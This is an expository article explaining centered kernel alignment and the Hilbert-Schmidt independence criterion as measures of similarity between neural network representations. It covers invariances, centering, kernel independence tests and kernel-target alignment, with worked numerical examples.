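# Centered kernel alignment and the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion as measures of similarity between neural network representations

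## What does it mean to compare the representations of two networks?

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how similarly two neural networks, or two layers of one network, represent the same inputs. Researchers compute it from the activations inside the networks, not from their outputs. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced it to the study of neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. CKA is a normalized form of the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a statistic that Gretton and colleagues proposed in 2005 for testing whether two variables are independent. HSIC grows with the scale of the activations, and the normalization removes this dependence. Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012) had already described the normalized version, called centered alignment, in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on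 Centered Alignment* as a way to choose good similarity functions for learning algorithms.

Researchers want such a score so they can check whether two networks trained from different random starting weights arrange the data in the same way, even though their final weights differ. Kornblith and colleagues also wanted to match layers across different architectures, and to compare networks of different sizes or with different training data. *FlowGenesis* (2026), for example, compares independently trained networks, some with different numbers of neurons, on the same 1,000 test examples. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes how neuroscientists compare networks with recordings of brain activity to find out which network models perception better.

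### Activations as a table

A neural network passes an input through a sequence of layers. Each neuron in a layer produces one number per input, called its activation. The layer's representation of an input is the list of its neurons' activations for that input, and the layer's width, p, is its number of neurons. The activations for n inputs form an activation matrix X with n rows and p columns. Each row holds the whole layer's response to one input, and each column holds one neuron's responses to all n inputs.

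A very small example is enough to show most of what matters. Take two networks, each with a layer of two neurons, and give both the same four inputs:

```
              X               Y
input 1     1   0           1   0
input 2    -1   0          -1   0
input 3     0   1           0   2
input 4     0  -1           0  -2
```

The four rows of X are the corners of a square when plotted with one axis per neuron. Doubling the second coordinate of each row gives Y, whose rows are the corners of a diamond twice as tall as it is wide.

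### Why neurons do not line up

Comparing X and Y column by column, neuron 1 against neuron 1, makes sense only if each column means the same thing in both networks. This is true of the outputs of two classifiers, where column five might mean "cat" in both, but the columns of intermediate layers have no agreed meaning. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde et al., 2023) calls the comparison of outputs functional similarity and distinguishes it from representational similarity, which concerns intermediate layers.

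The neurons of two networks can't be compared one by one, partly because they have no shared order. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with the corresponding weights in the next layer, does not change what the network computes. Layers can also differ in width, so a layer of 512 neurons can't be matched neuron for neuron with a layer of 2,048.

Rotation is the less obvious obstacle, because it can change every neuron's activations without changing what the next layer computes. The next layer uses X only through products XW, where W is its table of weights. Let Q be a rotation, so that QQᵀ = I, where Qᵀ is Q with its rows and columns exchanged and I is the identity matrix. If X is replaced by XQ and W by QᵀW, the product is still XQQᵀW = XW. In the example, a rotation by 45 degrees turns the rows of X into (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, −0.71), (−0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). A neuron in the next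 layer with weights (1, 0) output the first activation unchanged. With the new weights (0.71, 0.71), it computes 1, −1, 0, 0 from the rotated rows, just as it did from the original ones. But each old neuron now has a correlation of 0.71 with its closest new one. These correlations can be even lower in wider layers. For 1,024 uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, a suitable rotation reduces each of them to 1/32.

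Whether a layer's activations can be rotated, with the next layer's weights adjusted to compensate, depends on the architecture. A layer that ends in the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, cannot produce rotated activations that go below zero, even though the next layer could use them. In a transformer, the architecture of today's language models, every block reads and adds to a running vector called the residual stream. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) shows that the weights that read the stream can be adjusted to compensate for a rotation of it, to an accuracy of about 10⁻¹⁴ in a numerical check. The one obstruction is the normalization step between the stream and those weights. Rotating the stream without adjusting the weights changes the network's function.

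The size of that obstruction depends on what one holds fixed. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) shows that for RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, the only changes of coordinates that leave a transformer's parameters in their original form are reorderings and sign flips. The learned gain on each coordinate rules out the rest, but moving those gains into the neighbouring weights allows rotations again. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses the same freedom in choosing coordinates to widen a transformer without changing its function, so even the width of a layer is partly arbitrary.

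All this concerns what a network could look like, but training may still favour some coordinates. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) found that, contrary to the theory, individual coordinates of the residual stream are special in practice. The paper tentatively attributes this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales its updates separately for each coordinate.

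Individual neurons may still match across networks, and some studies have tested this. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) made an early attempt in *Convergent Learning*, with methods for pairing neurons one to one, one to many and many to many. For language models, the most direct evidence comes from *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024). They took five copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, that differed only in their random seed, and correlated every neuron of one copy with every neuron of the others over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). As a baseline, they repeated the search against randomly rotated layers. In the medium-sized version, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) had correlations more than 0.5 above the baseline, compared with about 4% in the small version.

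Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five small GPT-2 models through training and found a similar share of matching neurons, rising from 4.7% at 100,000 steps to 5.7% at 300,000. The share depends heavily on the threshold (11.3% at 0.4, 2.4% at 0.6). Switching off these few neurons disturbed the models' predictions far more than switching off all the others. Some neurons do match across networks, then, but a similarity score based on them would leave out most of the layer.

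### From neurons to pairs of inputs

The rows of X and Y correspond because both networks received the same inputs in the same order, but the columns do not. We can therefore describe each network by how similar it makes every pair of inputs, and then compare the two descriptions. Neuroscientists had used this method for years, calling it representational similarity analysis.

A kernel is a function that gives the similarity of two inputs. Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008), in *Kernel Methods in Machine Learning*, define it by the condition

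k(x, x′) = ⟨Φ(x), Φ(x′)⟩,

where Φ, the feature map, sends each input to a vector in some feature space and the angle brackets denote an inner product there. The simplest kernel is the ordinary dot product, for which Φ changes nothing. For input 1 and input 2 of X it gives 1·(−1) + 0·0 = −1, and for input 1 and input 3 it gives 0.

Squaring the dot product gives another kernel, with the feature map Φ(x) = (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²). Inputs 1 and 2 both map to (1, 0, 0), so their similarity is now 1, because this kernel doesn't distinguish an input from its negative. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), depends only on distance, and its width σ sets how fast similarity falls as distance grows. With σ = 1, inputs 1 and 2 of X are at distance 2 and have similarity e⁻² ≈ 0.14, while inputs 1 and 3 are at distance √2 and have similarity e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37. The Gaussian kernel's feature space has infinitely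 many dimensions, but this isn't a problem because we only need the values of k.

The Gram matrix is the n-by-n table of kernel values for all pairs of inputs. With the dot product it is simply K = XXᵀ for the first network and L = YYᵀ for the second:

```
K =   1  -1   0   0        L =   1  -1   0   0
     -1   1   0   0             -1   1   0   0
      0   0   1  -1              0   0   4  -4
      0   0  -1   1              0   0  -4   4
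```

Both tables are 4 by 4 however wide the layers are, so layers of different widths can be compared. The order of the neurons doesn't matter either, because the dot-product Gram matrix is a sum with one term per neuron, v₁v₁ᵀ + v₂v₂ᵀ + …, where v₁ is the first column of X, v₂ the second and so on (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026, *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*).

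Rotating the activations also leaves the Gram matrix unchanged, since (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. After the 45-degree rotation, the dot product of inputs 1 and 2 is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 and that of inputs 1 and 3 is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, which match the entries of K. Conversely, if two activation matrices of equal width have the same dot-product Gram matrix, one is a rotation of the other, possibly with a reflection. K therefore preserves the figure's shape and loses only its orientation. For example, the squared distance between inputs 1 and 3 can be computed from K as K₁₁ + K₃₃ − 2K₁₃ = 2.

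The Gram matrix can change even when the function the network computes does not. Suppose we add a third neuron to the first network, with activations 3, −3, 3, −3, and set all its outgoing weights to zero. The output stays the same, but the entry of K for inputs 1 and 3 changes from 0 to 9. Theiss and colleagues prove that a broad class of function-preserving changes to networks with one hidden layer can be reduced to adding, duplicating and rescaling neurons. They also show that, with enough spare neurons, two networks that compute the same function can have nearly uncorrelated Gram matrices.

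### Centering and size

Centering X means subtracting from each column its mean over the inputs, so that the mean of the points is at the origin. If the first neuron's output were 1 higher for every input, the rows would be (2, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The column means would be 1 and 0, and subtracting them would give the original X.

One can do the same to the Gram matrix without ever touching the activations, which is indispensable for kernels with an infinite feature space. The rule that Cortes and colleagues give is to take each entry, subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, and add the mean of the whole table. The shifted activations have the Gram matrix

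```
 4   0   2   2
 0   0   0   0
 2   0   2   0
 2   0   0   2
```

with row means 2, 0, 1, 1 and overall mean 1. The top left entry becomes 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1, its neighbour becomes 0 − 2 − 0 + 1 = −1, and the whole table turns into K. In matrix form this is HKH with H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ, where 1 stands for a column of n ones. For four inputs, H has 3/4 on the diagonal and −1/4 everywhere else. K and L are centered already, as every row sums to zero, so HKH = K and HLH = L.

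The Frobenius norm measures the size of a matrix as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. K has eight entries of magnitude 1, so ‖K‖ = √8 ≈ 2.83. L has four of magnitude 1 and four of magnitude 4, so ‖L‖ = √(4 + 64) = √68 ≈ 8.25. The smaller matrix XᵀX, which has one row and one column per neuron, always has the same norm as XXᵀ. Here it has 2 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is √(4 + 4) = √8. Using XᵀX takes much less computation when there are many inputs and few neurons.

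Dividing a Gram matrix by its norm removes overall scale. Afterward, the nonzero entries of K all have absolute value 0.35, while those of L have absolute value 0.12 for the first pair of inputs and 0.49 for the second. The effect of doubling one axis remains because it changed the figure's proportions as well as its size.

### Invariance

A similarity measure s is invariant to a family of transformations if applying a member of the family to either representation leaves the score unchanged, so that s(XA, YB) = s(X, Y) for all A and B in the family. A and B can differ. Four families matter most here.

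| Change to the activations | Formula | Effect on the dot-product Gram matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation: reorder the neurons | X → XP, with P a permutation matrix | none |
| Rotation, including reflection | X → XQ, with QQᵀ = I | none |
| Uniform scaling | X → aX, with a > 0 | multiplies every entry by a² |
| Any invertible linear map | X → XA, with A invertible | can change entries unevenly, as from K to L |

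Every permutation is a rotation in this broad sense, and every transformation in the table is an invertible linear map. A measure that is invariant to all invertible linear maps therefore has every other invariance in the table. Kornblith and colleagues point out that a measure has this invariance if it is invariant both to rotation and to rescaling neurons one at a time. This is because any invertible linear map is a rotation, followed by a separate rescaling of each axis and then another rotation.

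In the four-input example, Y is X times the matrix with 1 and 2 on its diagonal. This matrix is invertible, so a measure in the widest class must score X against Y the same as X against itself. A measure that is invariant only to rotation and uniform scaling can give the two comparisons different scores. The next layer could undo the doubling by halving one set of weights, just as it could undo a rotation, and researchers disagree about whether that makes the two representations the same. In some cases, even invariance to rotation is too permissive. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word embeddings, vectors that stand for words, in which each axis runs between a pair of opposites such as "bright" and "dark". If those embeddings are rotated, the axes lose their meaning.

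## What does the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion measure?

HSIC reduces two Gram matrices, K and L, each describing one network, to a single number. Two random variables x and y are independent if the value of one gives no information about the value of the other, and HSIC tests for independence by generalizing covariance.

### From covariance to features

The covariance of two random numbers is

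cov(x, y) = E[(x − E[x])(y − E[y])],

where E stands for the average over the distribution. It is positive if x and y tend to lie above their averages together. When x and y are vectors, every coordinate of x has a covariance with every coordinate of y, and these numbers make up the cross-covariance matrix. Its squared Frobenius norm is zero only if no coordinate of x correlates with any coordinate of y. In the four-input example, the cross-covariance matrix of X and Y (with the usual division by n − 1 = 3) has 2/3 and 4/3 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its squared norm is 4/9 + 16/9 ≈ 2.22.

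Zero covariance does not guarantee independence, however. Let x take the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability, and let y = x². Then x determines y, but their covariance is E[x³] − E[x]·E[x²] = 0, because y falls as x goes from −1 to 0 and rises by the same amount as x goes from 0 to 1.

Adding x² as a feature exposes the relationship. If we describe x by the pair (x, x²), the two covariances with y are 0 and 2/9, and the squared norm is 4/81 ≈ 0.049. Here we knew which feature to add. A kernel with a rich feature space supplies many features at once, so we don't have to guess which one to add.

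The standard feature space is the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which *A Practical Introduction to Kernel Discrepancies* (Schrab, 2025) builds up step by step. A Hilbert space is a vector space with an inner product, possibly with infinitely many dimensions, and in this one the vectors are functions of the input. The feature map Φ sends x to the function k(x, ·), whose value at any point is that point's similarity to x. With a Gaussian kernel, this function is a bump centered at x, and the space consists of weighted sums of such bumps and the limits of those sums. With the dot product as the kernel, the space contains only linear functions, f(x) = wᵀx. In both cases the inner product of f with Φ(x) is f(x), which is the "reproducing" property.

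### The cross-covariance operator and its norm

Let k be a kernel for x with feature map Φ, and l a kernel for y with feature map Ψ. The cross-covariance operator C plays the part of the cross-covariance matrix between Φ(x) and Ψ(y). For any function f in the first space and g in the second,

⟨f, Cg⟩ = cov(f(x), g(y)).

So C gives the covariance between any function of x in one space and any function of y in the other. HSIC is the squared Hilbert-Schmidt norm of C, which extends the squared Frobenius norm to infinitely many dimensions. With dot products as kernels, C is the ordinary cross-covariance matrix and HSIC equals the 2.22 computed above.

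To calculate the norm without handling infinite vectors, write C as E[Φ(x) ⊗ Ψ(y)] − E[Φ(x)] ⊗ E[Ψ(y)], where ⊗ is the outer product. The inner product of a ⊗ b with c ⊗ d is ⟨a, c⟩⟨b, d⟩, so squaring the difference leaves nothing but kernel values:

HSIC = E[k(x, x′) l(y, y′)] + E[k(x, x′)] · E[l(y, y′)] − 2 E[ E[k(x, x′) | x] · E[l(y, y′) | y] ].

Here (x′, y′) is a second pair, drawn independently of (x, y) from the same distribution. The first two terms come from the two halves of the difference, and the third is their cross term. If we center both kernels first, the three terms reduce to the average of k(x, x′)·l(y, y′). HSIC is therefore large when two draws that are alike in x also tend to be alike in y.

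Given n pairs of observations, the estimate is

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²,

where H is the centering matrix and tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. This trace equals the sum of the products of matching entries in HKH and HLH, so the work grows as n². Some papers divide by n², which makes no difference in the limit. The estimate is on average too high when n is small, and later work corrected this bias.

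Gretton and his co-authors proved in 2005 that the estimate approaches the true value at a rate of 1/√n, so halving the error takes about four times as many observations. Cribeiro-Ramallo, Kalinke and Szabó (2026), in *Minimax Lower Bounds of Kernel Discrepancy Estimation*, showed that no estimator can improve on this rate in the worst case. They use HSIC to mean the norm itself, not its square. Earlier proofs covered only certain kernels on Euclidean space. The new proof holds for general spaces and allows unbounded kernels such as the dot product.

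### The x and x² example

For the three values of x, the centered dot-product Gram matrix has 1 in two opposite corners, −1 in the other two and zeros elsewhere. The four corners of the centered Gram matrix for y are all 1/9. The products of matching entries cancel, so linear HSIC is exactly 0.

Now take Gaussian kernels with σ = 1 for both variables. The kernel values are 1 at distance 0, e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.607 at distance 1 and e^(−2) ≈ 0.135 at distance 2. After centering, the tables for x = −1, 0, 1 and y = 1, 0, 1 are

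```
centered K                centered L
 0.47  -0.08  -0.39        0.09  -0.17   0.09
-0.08   0.16  -0.08       -0.17   0.35  -0.17
-0.39  -0.08   0.47        0.09  -0.17   0.09
```

The nine products add up to 0.124. Each of the nine cells has probability 1/9, so the population value of HSIC is 0.124/9 ≈ 0.014. This value is small but not zero, and it comes mostly from the middle row and column, because the point x = 0 differs from the other two in both tables.

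### When does zero mean independence?

If x and y are independent, then f(x) and g(y) have zero covariance for any f and g, so HSIC is zero for any choice of kernels. The converse holds only if the function spaces are large enough. A kernel is universal if its functions can approximate every continuous function on a closed, bounded domain arbitrarily closely. The Gaussian kernel is universal, but the dot product is not. Gretton et al. proved in 2005 that with universal kernels, HSIC is zero exactly when x and y are independent. Continuous functions can approximate a function that is 1 on a set A and 0 outside it. So if all the covariances are zero, the probability that x lies in A and y lies in B equals the product of the two separate probabilities for any A and B, which is the definition of independence.

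Later work replaced universality with a weaker condition, that each kernel be characteristic on its own domain. A kernel is characteristic if no two different distributions have the same average feature vector. Gretton (2015), in *A simpler condition for consistency of a kernel independence test*, showed that this condition is enough for a common class of kernels. Diz-Castro, Febrero-Bande and González-Manteiga (2026), in *Kernel-based independence and mean independence tests for weakly dependent data*, extended the result to practically any space on which one can define probabilities.

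Both kernels have to be characteristic for an HSIC of zero to imply independence. Gretton's counterexample is a set of points spread evenly around a circle, with a characteristic kernel for the horizontal coordinate and a dot product for the vertical one. The coordinates depend on each other, but the two possible heights at any horizontal position average to zero, so HSIC is zero. Diz-Castro and colleagues prove that, in general, with a characteristic kernel on x and a dot product on y, HSIC is zero exactly when the average of y is the same for every x.

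In the x² example, the value of HSIC depends on which variable gets which kernel. With a Gaussian kernel on x and a dot product on y, HSIC is 0.018, because the average of y changes with x. With the kernels exchanged it is exactly 0, because x averages to zero whether y is 0 or 1. With dot products on both variables, HSIC detects only linear relationships, and a value of zero then establishes independence only for Gaussian distributions, as *Nonparametric Independence Testing for Small Sample Sizes* (2014) points out. Linear CKA, the form most common in work on neural networks, has the same restriction.

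### The kernel independence test

An estimate from a finite sample is practically never zero, even for independent variables, so a test of independence needs a threshold. *A Kernel Statistical Test of Independence* (Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2007) derives the estimate's distribution for large sample sizes n. If x and y are dependent, the estimate is approximately normal around the true value, with a standard deviation that shrinks as 1/√n. If they are independent, n times the estimate approaches a weighted sum of squared standard normal variables, λ₁z₁² + λ₂z₂² + …. The weights λ depend on the unknown distributions of x and y, so there is no universal table of thresholds.

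They tried two ways around this. The first was to shuffle the y values but not the x values, which destroys any dependence between them. Recomputing HSIC after each of 200 shuffles shows how large the estimate gets by chance. The second was to replace the weighted sum with a gamma distribution of the same mean and variance, both computed directly from the Gram matrices. Evaluating the statistic once and fitting the gamma distribution each take on the order of n² operations, while shuffling made the test require about 100 times as much computation.

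Their first experiment used variables that were dependent but uncorrelated. They drew two independent random numbers, rotated the pair by an angle between 0 and 45 degrees, added up to three dimensions of noise to each result, and mixed the coordinates of each with a random rotation. Classical rank correlations cannot detect this kind of dependence. A test that divided the space into cells and counted the points in each never detected it when each variable had four dimensions, even with 2,048 samples. The HSIC tests generally detected it as the angle approached 45 degrees, but they were unreliable at small angles, and also with 128 samples in two dimensions. The two ways of setting the threshold performed equally well.

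The second experiment tested whether five-line English extracts from Canadian parliamentary records depend on their French translations. For the independent case, the researchers paired each English extract with a random French one on the same topic, so that the test could not detect dependence from shared subject matter alone. Within each language, the kernel compared strings by the ten-character sequences they have in common. With only ten pairs of extracts, the shuffling test detected the dependence in all 300 repetitions on each of three topics (agriculture, fisheries and immigration). With a simpler kernel that compared word counts, it missed the dependence in 9% to 20% of the repetitions.

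The gamma approximation did badly here. With ten pairs it almost never detected a dependence, and with 50 it always detected it, but its false alarm rate was close to zero instead of the intended 5%. Gretton and colleagues attributed this to a poor variance estimate and recommended shuffling for text.

The text experiment has the same structure as a comparison of two networks. English and French strings share no features, just as neurons in different networks have no agreed correspondence. The test uses one kernel within each language and information about which extracts are paired.

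Shuffling kept the test slow for years. Laumann, Liu and Barahona (2026), in *A Martingale Kernel Independence Test*, removed the need for it by summing only the entries below the diagonal of the multiplied tables, row by row, and dividing the sum by an estimate of its spread. If the variables are independent, each new observation adds a term whose average, given all earlier ones, is essentially zero. The result then follows a standard normal distribution whatever the data, so one fixed threshold is enough. In simulations with up to 500 dimensions per variable, this test matched the error rates of the shuffling test and ran 25 to 60 times faster.

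### Relatives of HSIC

Independence has a second description: the joint distribution of x and y equals the product of their separate distributions. One can sample from the product by shuffling, as in the test. In the x² example the joint distribution gives probability 1/3 to each of three points, while the product spreads some probability over all six combinations. The joint probabilities minus the product probabilities are

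```
          x = -1   x = 0   x = 1
y = 1       1/9    -2/9     1/9
y = 0      -1/9     2/9    -1/9
```

HSIC measures how large the entries in this table are, accounting for how near the cells are to one another. For each pair of cells, we multiply the two entries together and then by k(x, x′)·l(y, y′). Summing over all 36 pairs gives 0.014 again.

The maximum mean discrepancy is a distance between two distributions. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) defines it as the largest difference between a function's averages under the two distributions, over all functions of norm at most 1 in the kernel's space. It equals the distance between the two average feature vectors. HSIC is the square of this discrepancy between the joint distribution and the product of the marginals, with k·l as the kernel on pairs.

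Distance covariance, which Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov (2008), in *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances*, introduced to statistics, looks like a different method. It uses no kernel, only the Euclidean distances between observations, and its normalized version, distance correlation, is zero only for independent variables. Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2013), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, proved that the squared distance covariance is exactly four times HSIC with the kernel

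k(z, z′) = ½(‖z‖ + ‖z′‖ − ‖z − z′‖).

For x and x², HSIC with this kernel is 2/81 ≈ 0.025 and the squared distance covariance is 8/81 ≈ 0.099. Squaring all three distances in the formula turns the kernel into the plain dot product, and HSIC can then no longer detect nonlinear dependence. Sejdinovic and colleagues also found that other kernels from the same family can give more sensitive tests than the usual one.

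Mutual information, the standard measure of dependence in information theory, is also zero exactly when the variables are independent, but HSIC does not estimate it, as Kornblith and colleagues point out. Mutual information depends only on probabilities. Between x and y = x² it is 0.918 bits, and dividing y by 10 leaves it unchanged because the new y still identifies the same outcomes. But HSIC with σ = 1 falls from 0.014 to 0.0002, because the two values of y are now close together and the kernel treats them as nearly the same.

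### Why raw HSIC is a poor similarity score

Two layers that respond to the same inputs are almost never independent, so it is more useful to measure how similar they are. Raw HSIC is a poor measure of similarity because it depends on the scale of the activations. In the four-input example, linear HSIC is 0.89 between X and itself, 2.22 between X and Y, and 7.56 between Y and itself. As a similarity score, this would make X more similar to Y than to itself, because Y has larger activations. Multiplying X by 10 would raise its HSIC with Y from 2.22 to 222 without changing the shape of the representation.

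A Gaussian kernel also responds to scale, but less regularly. Multiplying both x and x² by 10 raises HSIC from 0.014 to 0.148, and dividing both by 10 lowers it to 4 × 10⁻⁸. The value depends on how large the distances between inputs are relative to the bandwidth σ. If σ is far too large, the kernel treats all inputs as nearly identical, and if it is far too small, the kernel treats each input as similar only to itself. Schrab warns that in either case a maximum mean discrepancy can be close to zero even when the two distributions differ.

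The usual remedy is to set σ to the median distance between observations, as Gretton and colleagues did in their first experiment, or to a fraction of it, as Kornblith and colleagues did. σ then grows in proportion to the activations, so their scale no longer affects the result. However, *Kernel Tuning for the HSIC-Based Global Sensitivity Analysis of High-Dimensional Models* (2026) found this rule ineffective for models with high-dimensional inputs because of numerical instability.

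Even with a sensible bandwidth, the maximum HSIC differs between variables. At σ = 1, the HSIC of x with itself is 0.089 and that of x² with itself is 0.031. A score of 0.03 would therefore be nearly a perfect match for x² but about a third of the maximum for x.

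## Why are kernels centered before they are aligned?

Dividing the HSIC of two variables by the geometric mean of their self-HSICs puts every pair on the same scale, from 0 to 1. This ratio comes from work on how to choose a kernel for a classifier.

### Kernel-target alignment

Some classifiers use the data only through a Gram matrix. The best known is the support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest possible margin in the kernel's feature space. Its accuracy depends on the kernel, which people usually choose by training a classifier with each candidate and comparing the errors on held-out data. Cristianini, Elisseeff and colleagues proposed scoring the kernel before training any classifier in *On Kernel-Target Alignment* (2001).

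They compared it with the kernel that would be ideal for the task. If the labels y are +1 for one class and −1 for the other, the product yy′ is 1 for two inputs of the same class and −1 for two inputs of different classes. For n inputs these products form the label matrix yyᵀ. The alignment of K with the labels is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices, each treated as a vector of n² entries:

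A = ⟨K, yyᵀ⟩ / (‖K‖ · ‖yyᵀ‖) = yᵀKy / (n‖K‖),

where ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries.

They also used the score to combine kernels. Two kernels that are each aligned with the labels, but not with each other, combine into a kernel that is better aligned with the labels. If both have an alignment of 0.4 with the labels and their Gram matrices are at right angles, an equal mix has an alignment of 0.4·√2 ≈ 0.57.

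The experiments reweighted each eigenvector of a Gram matrix by its agreement with the known labels. On a breast cancer data set with 80% of the labels known, this raised the alignment with the remaining labels from 0.09 to 0.22. With only 20% known, the alignment rose from 0.07 to 0.27 on the known labels but fell from 0.08 to 0.03 on the others. The error of a support vector machine fell only very slightly.

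### What goes wrong without centering

Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2010) showed a flaw in this score in *Two-Stage Learning Kernel Algorithms*, using a data set with only two distinct points. A fraction *a* of the inputs are at −1 with label −1, and the rest are at +1 with label +1. The kernel is xx′ + 1. Any threshold between the two points classifies every input correctly, so the kernel should score 1.

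For two inputs drawn at random, the kernel is 2 if they lie at the same point and 0 if they don't, while yy′ is 1 or −1. Let s = a² + (1 − a)² be the probability that they lie at the same point. The average product of the kernel and yy′ is then 2s, the average squared kernel is 4s, and (yy′)² is always 1. Hence

A = 2s / √(4s) = √s = √((1 + (1 − 2a)²) / 2).

Suppose a fraction a of the inputs have label −1 and the rest have label 1, and a kernel equals 1 for two inputs of the same class and 0 otherwise. Without centering, its alignment with the kernel formed from products of labels is √(a² + (1 − a)²). This is 0.71 for balanced classes and rises as the classes become more unequal, although the task is no easier. A kernel that equals 1 for every pair cannot distinguish any two inputs, yet its uncentered alignment with the label kernel is (1 − 2a)².

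| Share a at −1 | xx′ + 1, uncentered | Constant kernel, uncentered | xx′ + 1, centered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1 |

The kernel xx′ + 1 has the feature map Φ(x) = (x, 1), whose average is (c, 1), where c = 1 − 2a is the average position. Subtracting the average leaves (x − c, 0), so the centered kernel is (x − c)(x′ − c). Centering the label kernel yy′ in the same way gives (y − c)(y′ − c). Since y = x, the two centered kernels are equal, and the centered score, which is their cosine, is 1 whenever 0 < a < 1. If a is 0 or 1, all inputs coincide, so both centered kernels are zero and the score is undefined.

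The "+ 1" in the kernel is a feature that all inputs share, so it raises every similarity by the same amount. Classes of unequal size give the label matrix a shared part too, because its average entry is c². Without centering, the cosine partly measures how well these two shared parts agree. Centering also makes both classes count equally. *Insights from Classifying Visual Concepts with Multiple Kernel Learning* (2011) writes the centered labels, up to scale, as 1/n₊ for each of the n₊ positive inputs and −1/n₋ for each of the n₋ negative ones.

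A simpler correction is to subtract the average entry of the Gram matrix from every entry, as in an ordinary correlation. This also gives 1 in the two-point example, but not if we move the points to 0 and 2, use the plain dot product and keep the classes balanced. The kernel is then 4 for two inputs at 2 and 0 for all other pairs, and its correlation with yy′ is only 1/√3 ≈ 0.58, while centering the features still gives 1. Cortes and colleagues reject the simpler correction because it has no direct relation to linear prediction in feature space, which is what these classifiers do.

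In the 2012 paper, Cortes and colleagues tested alignment with and without centering on five benchmark tasks. For each task, they measured how well the alignment of several Gaussian kernels correlated with the kernels' accuracy. With centering, the correlations ranged from 0.94 to 0.998. Without it, they were nearly as high on three tasks, but 0.86 on a fourth (kinematics) and −0.45 on the fifth (splice), where better-aligned kernels tended to do worse. Each correlation was computed from only six to eight kernels.

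### The definition and its sampling error

Cortes and colleagues define the centered alignment of two kernels k and l, with centered versions k_c and l_c, as

ρ(k, l) = E[k_c l_c] / √(E[k_c²] · E[l_c²]).

For a sample, the centered Gram matrices replace the kernels:

ρ̂(K, L) = ⟨HKH, HLH⟩ / (‖HKH‖ · ‖HLH‖).

The three averages in the first formula are the HSIC of the two variables and the HSIC of each variable with itself. This cosine is never negative, because every Gram matrix has the form UUᵀ and ⟨UUᵀ, VVᵀ⟩ = ‖UᵀV‖² ≥ 0.

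They also bound the gap between the sample value and the true value. Suppose that k(x, x) never exceeds R² and l(x, x) never exceeds S². With probability at least 1 − δ,

|ρ − ρ̂| ≤ 18β [ 3/n + 8√(ln(6/δ) / 2n) ],

where β is R²S² divided by the smaller of E[k_c²] and E[l_c²]. The gap therefore shrinks as 1/√n, but the constants are very large. In the balanced two-point example β is 2, and at 95% confidence the bound falls below 1, the full range of the score, only at about 200,000 inputs. The 3/n term accounts for a bias that comes from the diagonal of the Gram matrix, where each input is paired with itself. Cristianini and colleagues had already noted that removing the diagonal would correct the bias in their version, but they kept it for simplicity.

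### High alignment and good predictors

The case for choosing kernels by alignment rests on a theorem that a well-aligned kernel admits an accurate predictor. The predictor is a weighted vote,

h(x) = E[y′ k_c(x, x′)] / √E[k_c²],

in which each labeled input x′ votes for its own label with a weight equal to its centered similarity to x. In classification, the sign of h(x) is the predicted class. If the labels average zero, the average of y·h(x) is exactly ρ, the alignment with the labels. The size of h(x) never exceeds Γ, the largest root-mean-square similarity of any single input, relative to the average over all inputs. The probability of a wrong sign is then at most 1 − ρ/Γ. For regression, with labels scaled so that E[y²] = 1, the mean squared error of h is at most 2(1 − ρ).

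The 2001 paper had a similar theorem for uncentered alignment, but Cortes and colleagues found that its proof is wrong. The proof implicitly assumes that Γ equals 1, which is true only if the squared kernel is constant.

The theorems on centered alignment omit a condition they need, that the labels average zero. In the two-point example with a = 0.1, ρ is 1, so the regression theorem bounds the error at 0. But the predictor h(x) is x − 0.8, which misses every label by 0.8 and has a mean squared error of 0.64. Centering the labels first removes the discrepancy. For classification, the bound weakens to 1 − ρ(1 − c²)/Γ, where c is the average label.

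Cortes and colleagues prove that high alignment is sufficient for a good predictor but, as they point out, not that it is necessary. The alignments in their experiments were too low for the theorem to be informative. On the splice dataset, their best combined kernel had an alignment of 0.124. Since Γ is never below 1, the theorem can at best guarantee an error below about 88%, while the support vector machine's actual error was 13.9%. The high correlations with accuracy are therefore better evidence for the score than the theorem is. *Alignment-Sensitive Minimax Rates for Spectral Algorithms with Learned Kernels* (2025) similarly describes bounds of this type as typically too loose to explain how quickly methods that adapt their kernel can learn.

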